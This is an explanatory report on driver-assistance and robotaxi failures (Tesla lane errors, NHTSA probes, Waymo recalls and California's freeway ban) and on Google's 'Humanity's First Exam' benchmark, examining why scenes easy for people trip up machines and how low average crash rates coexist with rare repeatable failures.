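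The software can use some kinds of knowledge only if engineers build or train them in. Four months after the crash, California painted chevrons inside the gore to show that it was not a lane. NTSB investigators had asked Tesla whether such markings would have prevented the error. Tesla said they would have made no difference to the software in that car but might help newer versions tell a gore from a lane.

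Tesla's updates in 2018 addressed both problems. The first, released in March, was meant to improve recognition of faded lines. Tesla tried 13 times to send it to the Model X in the nine days before the crash, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. The second, in June, added an immediate alert if the driver's hands were off the wheel and the software detected unusual lane lines, or found neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead. The NTSB did not know whether either update would have prevented the crash. The June alert helps only if the software detects a problem, and a detector that follows a false line with high confidence may not detect one.

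### Curves, hills and shadows in 2018

Neither one crash nor an experiment with stickers shows how common lane errors were in ordinary driving. Tests on public roads that year give a better idea. IIHS (2018), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, drove five cars with driver assistance through three curves and over three hills, with no other traffic around. It planned six runs of each. The table gives the number of valid runs in which the car stayed in its lane without touching a line or switching off its steering:

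| Car | Curves | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| BMW 5-series (2017) | 3 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class (2017) | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2018) | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Tesla Model S (2016) | 17 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Volvo S90 (2018) | 9 of 17 | 9 of 16 |

The curves were gentle, with radii of 1,300 to 2,000 feet, but three of the five cars failed to stay in their lane in about half of the runs or more. The Model 3 stayed in its lane in every run, so its good results on the sharp bends at the Duke track may be due to the car rather than the bends.

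Hills are difficult because the crest hides the markings beyond it. A human driver assumes the road continues and holds the wheel steady. The Model S swerved left and right at the crest until it settled back into the lane. It crossed a line in 12 of 18 runs and rarely warned the driver to take over.

The results also show that no single ranking of scenarios applies to every machine. Hills were much harder than curves for the Model S, while the E-Class did better on hills, although with so few runs its difference could be due to chance. The two Teslas, which ran different versions of Autopilot, did almost equally well on curves, but on hills one stayed in its lane 17 times and the other only 5. IIHS did not count how often human drivers leave their lane on the same roads, so the claim that these scenes are easy for people again rests on judgement.

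The cars also failed in different ways. The BMW switched off its steering in 16 of its 30 runs, while the Volvo crossed the line in 8 of its 17 runs on curves. Both are failures to keep the lane, but a system that switches itself off might at least have detected that it had lost the markings.

The Model 3 also made the opposite error, slowing when it didn't need to. In 180 miles on the road, it slowed unexpectedly 12 times, seven of them when there were tree shadows on the road. The others involved oncoming vehicles in another lane or vehicles crossing far ahead. A driver would surely notice an unnecessary slowdown every 15 miles on average, but IIHS described them as mild and not unsafe in the conditions at the time.

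On the same roads, the engineers saw each of the other four cars fail to respond to a stopped vehicle, but not the Model 3. A low threshold would produce this pattern of few misses and many false alarms. IIHS did not report enough detail to confirm that explanation, and the Model 3 might also have had better sensors or software.

Its emergency braking behaved quite differently. With cruise control off, the two Teslas were the only cars that hit a stationary target at 31 mph on the test track, but with it on, they braked early and gently and avoided the target. As in the Duke tests, the result depended on which function was controlling the car, perhaps because a false alarm is more dangerous when the car brakes hard.

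### What has changed by 2026

The cars and software in these tests are now eight or more years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about a car sold today. But false lines still cause errors in more recent research tests. *LanEvil* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is a set of about 90,000 simulated images that tests lane detectors with 14 kinds of natural illusion, such as shadows and reflections. The illusions lowered the average accuracy of widely used detectors by about 5%, and shadows had the largest effect, at about 7%. Researchers get much larger losses with marks designed to mislead.

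Most of the evidence about cars now on the road comes from two NHTSA investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, FSD is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Unlike the lane-keeping functions tested in 2018, it also makes turns and responds to traffic lights.

#### Lane errors

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering about 2.9 million vehicles. It had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. The incidents fall into three groups, though some complaints alleged more than one type of error:

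| Alleged error | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or turning toward oncoming lanes, or crossing a double yellow line | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that a particular scene can cause the same failure repeatedly. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

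By December 2025 the complaints had risen to 62, with 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These counts don't give a failure rate. Owners don't report every error, and some complaints may be mistaken. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of miles driven with FSD on, which would provide a denominator.

It is also unclear how many of these were failures to see a line. A car that crosses a double yellow line may have missed it, relied on a faulty map, or detected it correctly but planned a bad path. For each crash, NHTSA has asked what the software perceived, whether that was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. The answers could distinguish these causes much better than the complaints can. Electrek reported that the investigation was still running in March 2026.

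#### Poor visibility

NHTSA began the other investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in glare, fog or similar conditions. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). This stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarises the first stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more incidents.

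FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether the software detects poor visibility and alerts the driver early enough for the driver to respond. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

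Glare and fog are hard for people too, so these crashes are weak evidence for a mismatch between human and machine difficulty. The more relevant failure is that the software did not detect how poor its visibility was. Drivers blinded by the sun usually know it, even if they don't slow down. Tesla developed an update to the detection software after reporting the fatal crash, and found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla reported too few crashes because of gaps in its data.

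In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for information that a crash count cannot provide, including the visibility software's thresholds and counts of its correct detections, misses and false alarms. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased misses. It asked, too, about a 2024 update that changed the degraded-vision alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to respond.

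*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) reports another fatal crash, in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey. According to Tesla's data, driver assistance was on, but the cause has not been established. Without a public log like the one from Mountain View, outsiders cannot tell whether the software lost a line, followed a false one or failed in some other way.

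## Waymo's recalls over poles, gates, floods and closed lanes

Failures of Waymo's driverless taxis are better documented than those of Tesla's cars. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its cars has to describe it to NHTSA in a Part 573 report, named after the regulation that requires it. Waymo filed at least seven of these reports between June 2024 and November 2026. It owns its whole fleet, so it could respond to each defect by changing the software, the maps or the places where the cars drive.

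| Recall | Scene | Cars covered | Known events | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Utility pole in an alley | 672 | 1 collision | Judging whether the object mattered |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Detection or response |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Predicting the bus's movements and setting priorities |
| May 2026 | Flooded road | 3,791 | 1 car entered the water | Choosing a response |
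| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Recognition, priorities or both |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries | Recognition, avoidance or both |
| November 2026 | Officer directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision | Probably remembering an instruction |

Unlike the complaints about Tesla's cars, Waymo's recall reports often explain what the software had detected before the car went wrong. But Waymo wrote the reports itself, and in the five from June 2024 to June 2026 it gave no answer in the field for the cause of the defect, so the explanations come from other fields. The reports also leave out how often the cars handled the same kind of scene correctly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

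### A pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. A person would have seen a post standing in the way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo's cars could hit a pole when four conditions coincided:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
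- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Such an estimate is useful because a car that treated every object as solid would brake for a drifting plastic bag. The software can only score an object it has already detected, so the error came after detection, when the software estimated whether the object mattered. That step needs its own threshold, and a car that ignores a pole because of a low score looks the same to an outside observer as a car that never detected it.

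The fourth condition means that an emptier alley could be harder for this software than a cluttered one. A rubbish bin or a parked car next to the pole might have prevented the collision, because the Waymo would have steered clear of it.

Waymo had updated the software and the map in every car by June 6. The new map has a hard road edge between such poles and the driveable surface. That edge should keep a car away from a pole even if the software underestimates the damage, but only where the map is correct.

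### Gates and chains

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to either how the software detected the object or how the car responded. These two categories cover almost every possible cause, from failing to detect a chain to braking too late for a gate.

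Chains are probably harder to detect than gates, because a chain is thin and the road is visible behind it. A human driver could also miss a chain at dusk, but few would hit a closed gate in daylight. The report does not count chains and gates separately, so we can't tell how many of the 16 collisions a person would have avoided easily.

Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024, starting with 22 reports of collisions or other unexpected behaviour. Waymo finished installing the improved software in December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025, when none of its cars still ran the old version. It wrote that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions but gave no figure. NHTSA closed the investigation after 14 months without further action, citing the recalls over poles and gates, according to *US closes probe into Waymo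 self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025).

### Stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop and wait for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

These cars had responded to the bus, so a failure to detect it does not explain the error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its software to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The software sometimes calculated that a waiting car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and it then put moving out of the way ahead of continuing to wait.

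That feature was not new, but the error appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The new predictions caused the software to determine, wrongly, that the car was in the way. A scene can therefore become harder for a machine even when neither the scene nor the software's ability to detect a bus has changed. A test passed in July, before the release, would not have revealed the problem.

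The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued too early. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October its engineers traced the behaviour while looking into a rise in cars passing stopped buses. The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about one such car, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. The citations probably undercount the errors, since someone has to see or film a car before it gets a ticket.

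In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had failed, and most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One possible reason the violations continued is that the 2025 recall covered only cars that responded to the bus and then moved off too soon. A car that never slows down makes a similar mistake for a different reason, which the fix might not address.

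### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as one in which the cars may slow but not stop when they detect such water on faster roads.

This is the clearest case of a failure to act, because the software identified the danger correctly but responded too weakly. The report gives no reason for this, but the designers may have preferred slowing to stopping because a stationary car on a fast road can be hit from behind.

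The flood recall is a weaker example of a mismatch between human and machine difficulty, because people also drive into floods. A driver can see that a road is flooded but often can't see how deep the water is.

On the day of the incident, Waymo first responded by restricting driving at times and places with an elevated risk of floods on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. These restrictions made the fleet safer but did not improve how the software handles floodwater. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

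### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026). During 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction, and the problem came back after several attempts to fix it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
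| From April 20 | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to how it handled closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installed new software, and freeway driving began to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | There were eight more incidents in closed lanes |
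| November 6 | Waymo updated its software again |
| November 9 | Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| November 11 | California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving took effect |

#### The June recall

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why the cars entered a construction zone. The software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or done both.

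The difference affects which fix would work. If a car moves into a closed lane to avoid a truck drifting toward it, the software might have detected every cone and still ranked the truck as the greater danger. Better cone detection would not prevent that error, but it might help a car that had not recognised the closure.

In its chronology, Waymo says the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs, which puts the failure at the perception stage. It is less specific about the seven Bay Area cars. It kept the "and/or" between explanations and did not publish which applies to each car, though it presumably has recordings that would show this. The 13 entries are not a complete count, because Waymo says it also considered "other events".

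The software update addressed both explanations. According to an amended version of the same report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted on July 2, the update helps the cars recognize construction zones better and gives a higher priority to avoiding them. The cars also now slow down when the software detects that they may be in one. Slowing down by mistake does fairly little harm, so the software can use a low threshold for it.

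Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction in advance and to let remote staff help a car that had entered a construction zone. As with the pole and flood recalls, part of the remedy was to rely less on the car's ability to interpret the road on its own.

#### The November recall and California's ban

Waymo filed the next recall, number 26E086, on November 19. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), it lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

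The filing seems to leave open the same question as the June report. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins credits those words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but links them to the recall filing. Waymo's November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure" to closed freeway lanes, and three days later the three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. Neither Rivers nor Wilkins says whether the cars had the update by then.

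Before Waymo filed this recall, the DMV had ordered it to stop driving and testing on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The DMV also said the latest incidents had happened after earlier restrictions and corrective action. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. On November 18, Waymo also suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

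Another incident, the day after the one in Burlingame, also contributed to the ban. A Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. It moved briefly onto the shoulder, apparently to overtake them, before the police blocked its way. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes the car as unable to recognise a blockade. The car probably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to go round them. If so, it treated them as slow traffic and failed to recognise that they were holding other cars back, which almost any driver would have understood.

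#### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November 19 recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

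A driver told to wait knows the instruction still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer. The software seems to have detected and followed the signal, then stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

Waymo also had to take its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they could not cope without working traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

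### Why cones were easier on the test track

Two of the three Teslas in the Duke study avoided a row of cones in every run, but Waymo's more automated cars repeatedly drove past cones into closed lanes. Construction zones are therefore not easy for machines in general, even if some machines handle one version well.

Both scenes contain cones but require different behaviour. The cones on the track blocked the lane, so a car could pass the test by treating them as obstacles. On a freeway, cones mark the boundary of a closed area, and the gaps between them can be wide enough for a car, so a car that avoids every cone can still end up among the road workers.

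The Bay Area cars drove between the cones, and Waymo's June filing with NHTSA mentions no collisions with them, so the software may have detected the cones as separate objects without recognising that together they closed a lane. A human driver makes that connection almost automatically. If this explanation is right, making each cone easier to see would help only a little.

However, the Teslas might not be any better at construction zones than Waymo's cars, and might well be worse. Each Tesla did only ten runs, with a yellow line to guide it. Waymo's failures come from a fleet of thousands that must have passed many closures. A car that failed at one closure in 100 would have about a 90% chance of completing ten runs without an error.

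The incidents were also concentrated in time. Of the 16 freeway entries with a known exact date, 15 happened on three days (five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9). Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until someone intervenes. Human drivers differ more from one another, so one driver's mistake at a closure is weaker evidence that the next driver will make it.

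This makes the number of incidents hard to interpret. Seven cars entering construction lanes in one day may reflect one confusing layout rather than seven independent failures. Such a layout is also more dangerous, because one car after another may drive into it.

### Waymo's account of the recalls

Waymo describes the recalls as evidence that its safety process works. Wilkins quotes a spokesperson who called the two November filings "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company expands into more complex driving environments. eWeek reports that after the June recall, Waymo said it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, notified state and federal regulators, and decided to file a voluntary recall.

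Some evidence supports this view. Waymo had finished updating its cars before it filed four of the seven recalls (those over the pole, the gates, the school buses and the officer). It decided on the flood recall four days after a single event with nobody on board. A carmaker that depended on owners to report problems and bring in their cars could hardly have acted that fast.

A "voluntary" recall is one that NHTSA did not order, but a company that finds a safety defect still has to report it. In the pole and gate reports, Waymo wrote that it was filing to fulfil its reporting obligations. NHTSA was already investigating collisions with gates and the passing of school buses when Waymo filed the recalls over those problems.

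The freeway incidents fit Waymo's account least well. Waymo changed its software or operations after the April incidents, in June and on November 6, and cars drove into closed lanes after each change. The changes may still have had an effect, since the number of freeway miles may have grown, and the November recall covers two generations of Waymo's driving system while the June recall covers only one. Without the number of closures that the cars passed, nobody can tell from the recall reports whether the failure rate rose or fell.

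### How a low crash rate can coexist with absurd failures

Waymo's overall safety record is strong despite these incidents. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Waymo also claims a 13-fold reduction, or about 92%, in crashes that cause serious injury or death, TNW reported in June. Rivers noted that Waymo's figure for serious crashes was 95% by the time of the November recalls. These are the company's own comparisons, and the results depend on which human drivers count as comparable, but that choice is unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

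The average and the failures are compatible because the average weights each kind of scene by its share of the miles driven. If *w* is that share and *r* is the crash rate in that kind of scene, the overall rate is *w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …*, with one term for each kind of scene. A scene that makes up a tiny share of the miles has little effect on the overall rate, even if the cars handle it badly.

Here is an invented example. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some long distance, and 0.1% of the miles involve unusual scenes such as closed lanes. A driverless fleet covers the same distance. It is much safer than people in ordinary driving but ten times as dangerous in the unusual scenes:

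| Type of scene | Share of miles | Human crashes | Driverless crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 99.9 | 17 |
| Unusual | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 18 |

The fleet still has 82% fewer crashes overall than people do. Even if it were 100 times as dangerous in the unusual scenes as human drivers, it would have 27 crashes in total, or 73% fewer.

The large safety gain in ordinary driving is plausible because many human drivers crash for reasons other than a difficult scene. Waymo's spokesperson attributed the company's safety record to fewer crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error". A drunk driver may hit a car that any sober person would have seen. Software does not get drunk or look at a phone, so it can avoid many of these crashes without perceiving the road better than an attentive person does.

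The recall incidents also barely affect the injury figures, even though they include some of the most alarming behaviour. There were no injuries in the collisions with the pole and the gates, no collisions in the school bus cases, and no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents behind the closed-lane recall. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no injury crash.

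Rare failures can happen regularly when the fleet is large. According to Fortune, Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. If the software could not handle a scene that came up once in 100,000 rides, the fleet would fail in it about five times a week. Someone would probably film one of those failures, and viewers might conclude that the cars drive badly in general. The failure would be weak evidence of that, because software can have a narrow gap in its abilities and still drive well elsewhere. It would be stronger evidence about a human driver, because a person who can't recognise a police roadblock is probably drunk or distracted and may be about to make other mistakes.

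However, the narrow gap could still be harmful even though the average is good. Freeway rides began only in late 2025, and Waymo suspended or restricted them several times, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. The average therefore reflects little freeway driving, and even less driving through freeway construction zones. It also combines many software versions, including the one that made cars drive past stopped school buses.

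The lack of injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents also doesn't prove much. If each entry had a 24% chance of causing an injury, there would still be a 5% chance of no injuries in 11 entries. The real risk may be far lower, but these incidents alone can't establish that. They also put road workers at risk, who get no direct benefit from the car's good record elsewhere.

The injury figures do include crashes in scenes that people find difficult. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers struck a 9-year-old who was crossing the road between intersections near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to the NTSB. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The speed limit was 25 mph, and the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations. To decide whether this was the same kind of machine failure as in the pole or closed-lane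 cases, investigators would need to establish when the child became visible, when the software detected the child, and whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

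## Humanity's First Exam: questions easy for people that vision models miss

None of the driving cases so far includes a measurement of how often people fail in the same scene. A Google test does measure human failures, but on questions about images and text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of 544 short questions. Researchers tried a quarter of them on people and gave all of them to 18 AI models, six times each. Google released the test on November 24 (Kelly, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, 2026).

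All 18 are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. About 58% of the questions include an image. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign with letters in different colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

### How Google chose the questions

The researchers began with social media posts in which users showed new models making elementary mistakes. They worked out 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, reading a chart or following a formatting rule, and wrote new "seed" questions for each skill. A seed had to meet two main conditions:

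- At least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.
- Reviewers judged that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

The last requirement, which the researchers call "shock value", means they deliberately looked for cases where human judgement and machine performance differ, so the test can't show that such cases are common.

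Each seed then got four variants, which changed details such as names or layout but kept the task the same. Each variant also had to be answered incorrectly by at least one model on a panel that had grown to seven. This produced 315 families of five questions each.

Four people tried each seed on their own, using pen and paper but no calculator or web search. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the seed. They dropped another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous images or wrong reference answers, and removed one variant from each remaining family. The final test has 136 families of four.

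Reviewers had judged all 64 rejected seeds easy for people, but at least two of the four people who tried each one got it wrong. The reviewers therefore misjudged difficulty even for people in about a fifth of cases.

The questions are easy for people, who answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, and the researchers attribute all 50 errors to human slips. A fresh group of people would probably score slightly lower, because the researchers used these same answers to decide which seeds to keep. On a single try, 12 of the 18 models scored above 90.8% across the whole test.

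### Sixteen correct answers

Single-try accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. The researchers' main measure is much stricter. It is the probability that the model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, sixteen tries in total.

They estimate it from the model's six answers to each question. If *c* of the six are correct, the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. This equals 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one wrong answer among the family's 24 cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

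Small error rates compound quickly under such a rule. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets sixteen answers right in a row with probability *p*¹⁶. For *p* = 0.98 this is 0.72, so a model that gets one answer in 50 wrong would fail more than a quarter of the families.

The five best models did considerably better than this formula predicts:

| Model | One try | All sixteen, if errors were independent | All sixteen, measured |
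|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |

Their measured average is 85.8%, higher than predicted because the errors are not independent. A model tends to miss the same questions repeatedly and answer most others correctly every time. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.8% chance of answering a question correctly in one try, and only a 97.9% chance of getting it right at least once in four. Nearly all its errors fell on about a dozen questions that it almost never solved.

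Less accurate models are more erratic. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the sixteen-try measure came from questions a model missed all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once in sixteen tries. That standard is lenient, since a model can easily meet it while always failing one of a family's four questions. For GPT-6.2 Astra in particular, it seems more accurate to say that there are a few questions it can't answer.

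This matters for safety because a second try can catch a random error but not one that happens every time. The seven Waymo cars that drove into construction lanes on the same day may have made a repeatable error.

People might do poorly on the sixteen-try measure too. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being correct, a person would get all sixteen right only 21% of the time. The researchers did not test this, since each person tried a seed only once and nobody tried the variants.

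### One hard question in a family of four

A model that fails one question is only slightly more likely to fail closely related ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the sixteen-try measure, close to the 77.4% it would have scored if its failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question.

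Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced 11 failures. The researchers had checked that all four involved the same task and had unambiguous answers.

So the type of task predicts failure only loosely. Something about the image or wording makes one question much harder for the models than others of the same type, even though the person writing them considered them equivalent. A tester who tries only one question of each type could easily pick one of the three that cause no trouble.

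### Why images are harder

About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. Models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

The language model that assigned these causes was one of the 18 models tested. A second model from another company classified 72% of the errors as perception errors and assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, so the overall figure is probably about right.

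Most questions in the test have images, so most errors would be expected to be visual. But the models also made at least about twice as many errors per question on images as on text.

The 73% also mostly describes weaker models. Based on the error rates the researchers report, the five best models produced only about 9% of all wrong answers, while the two worst produced a third. The scores on the sixteen-try measure show how much the models differ:

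| Model | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

Most of the models are clearly worst at vision, but GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on vision as on reasoning and language, so the weakness may be temporary.

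These models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort the models put into it. More effort helps a lot on text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high lifted its sixteen-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Across the 18 models, more effort raised scores by an average of 28.5 percentage points on questions about following constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects.

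A likely reason is that a model can use reasoning to correct a mistake in a procedure, but not to recover a detail it missed in the image. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 35.9% to 55.7% on vision with more effort, so some models seem to get more out of an image when they reason for longer.

### People and models find different categories hard

Among the question categories, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on maths and algorithms (76%). The models showed the reverse order, scoring 83% on vision and 98% on maths and algorithms.

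The same reversal appears in a finer comparison of 19 skills. The rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and 0 no relation. With only 19 skills, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to −0.85. Some skill scores are also based on very few questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, but the final test included only two logical deduction seeds.

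Three of four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence, and three of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. These lapses of attention, made without tools, do not mean that the people lacked the skill. The reversal therefore partly reflects people's carelessness at tedious text tasks that software does reliably.

In the final test, questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three solved. The models' single-try accuracy was 89% on the first group and 93% on the second. On 60 of the 86 seeds that everyone solved, at least one model failed at least once.

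This result is less striking than it sounds, because four people are too few to separate the two groups well. A question that 90% of people can solve has a 66% chance of being solved by all four and a 29% chance of being solved by exactly three, so many questions in the two groups were probably about equally hard for people. The researchers had also removed every question that fewer than three people solved. The test therefore contains few questions that are really hard for people and can't show whether models would find such questions harder.

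### How selection distorts the comparison

People's accuracy by category is based on all 315 candidate seed questions, but the models' accuracy is based on the 136 that remained, so the researchers compare only the order of the categories, not the percentages. For the five models they used while writing the seeds, the order across all 315 was the same as the models' order on the 136, so the difference between the sets probably doesn't explain the reversal.

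A bigger problem is that every question had to defeat a model. Selecting for failure can hide a strong link between human and machine difficulty, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone writes 1,000 questions, and those that are hard for people are ten times as likely to defeat a model:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 900 | 100 |
| Share that the model misses | 2% | 20% |
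| Questions kept because the model missed them | 18 | 20 |

The kept set contains 18 questions that are easy for people and 20 that are hard, and the model missed all of them. Nobody could tell from this set how well human difficulty had predicted the model's failures. If the author then drops the 20 hard questions, only easy ones that the model fails remain. Such a test can therefore exist even if people's intuition about what is hard for a machine is usually right.

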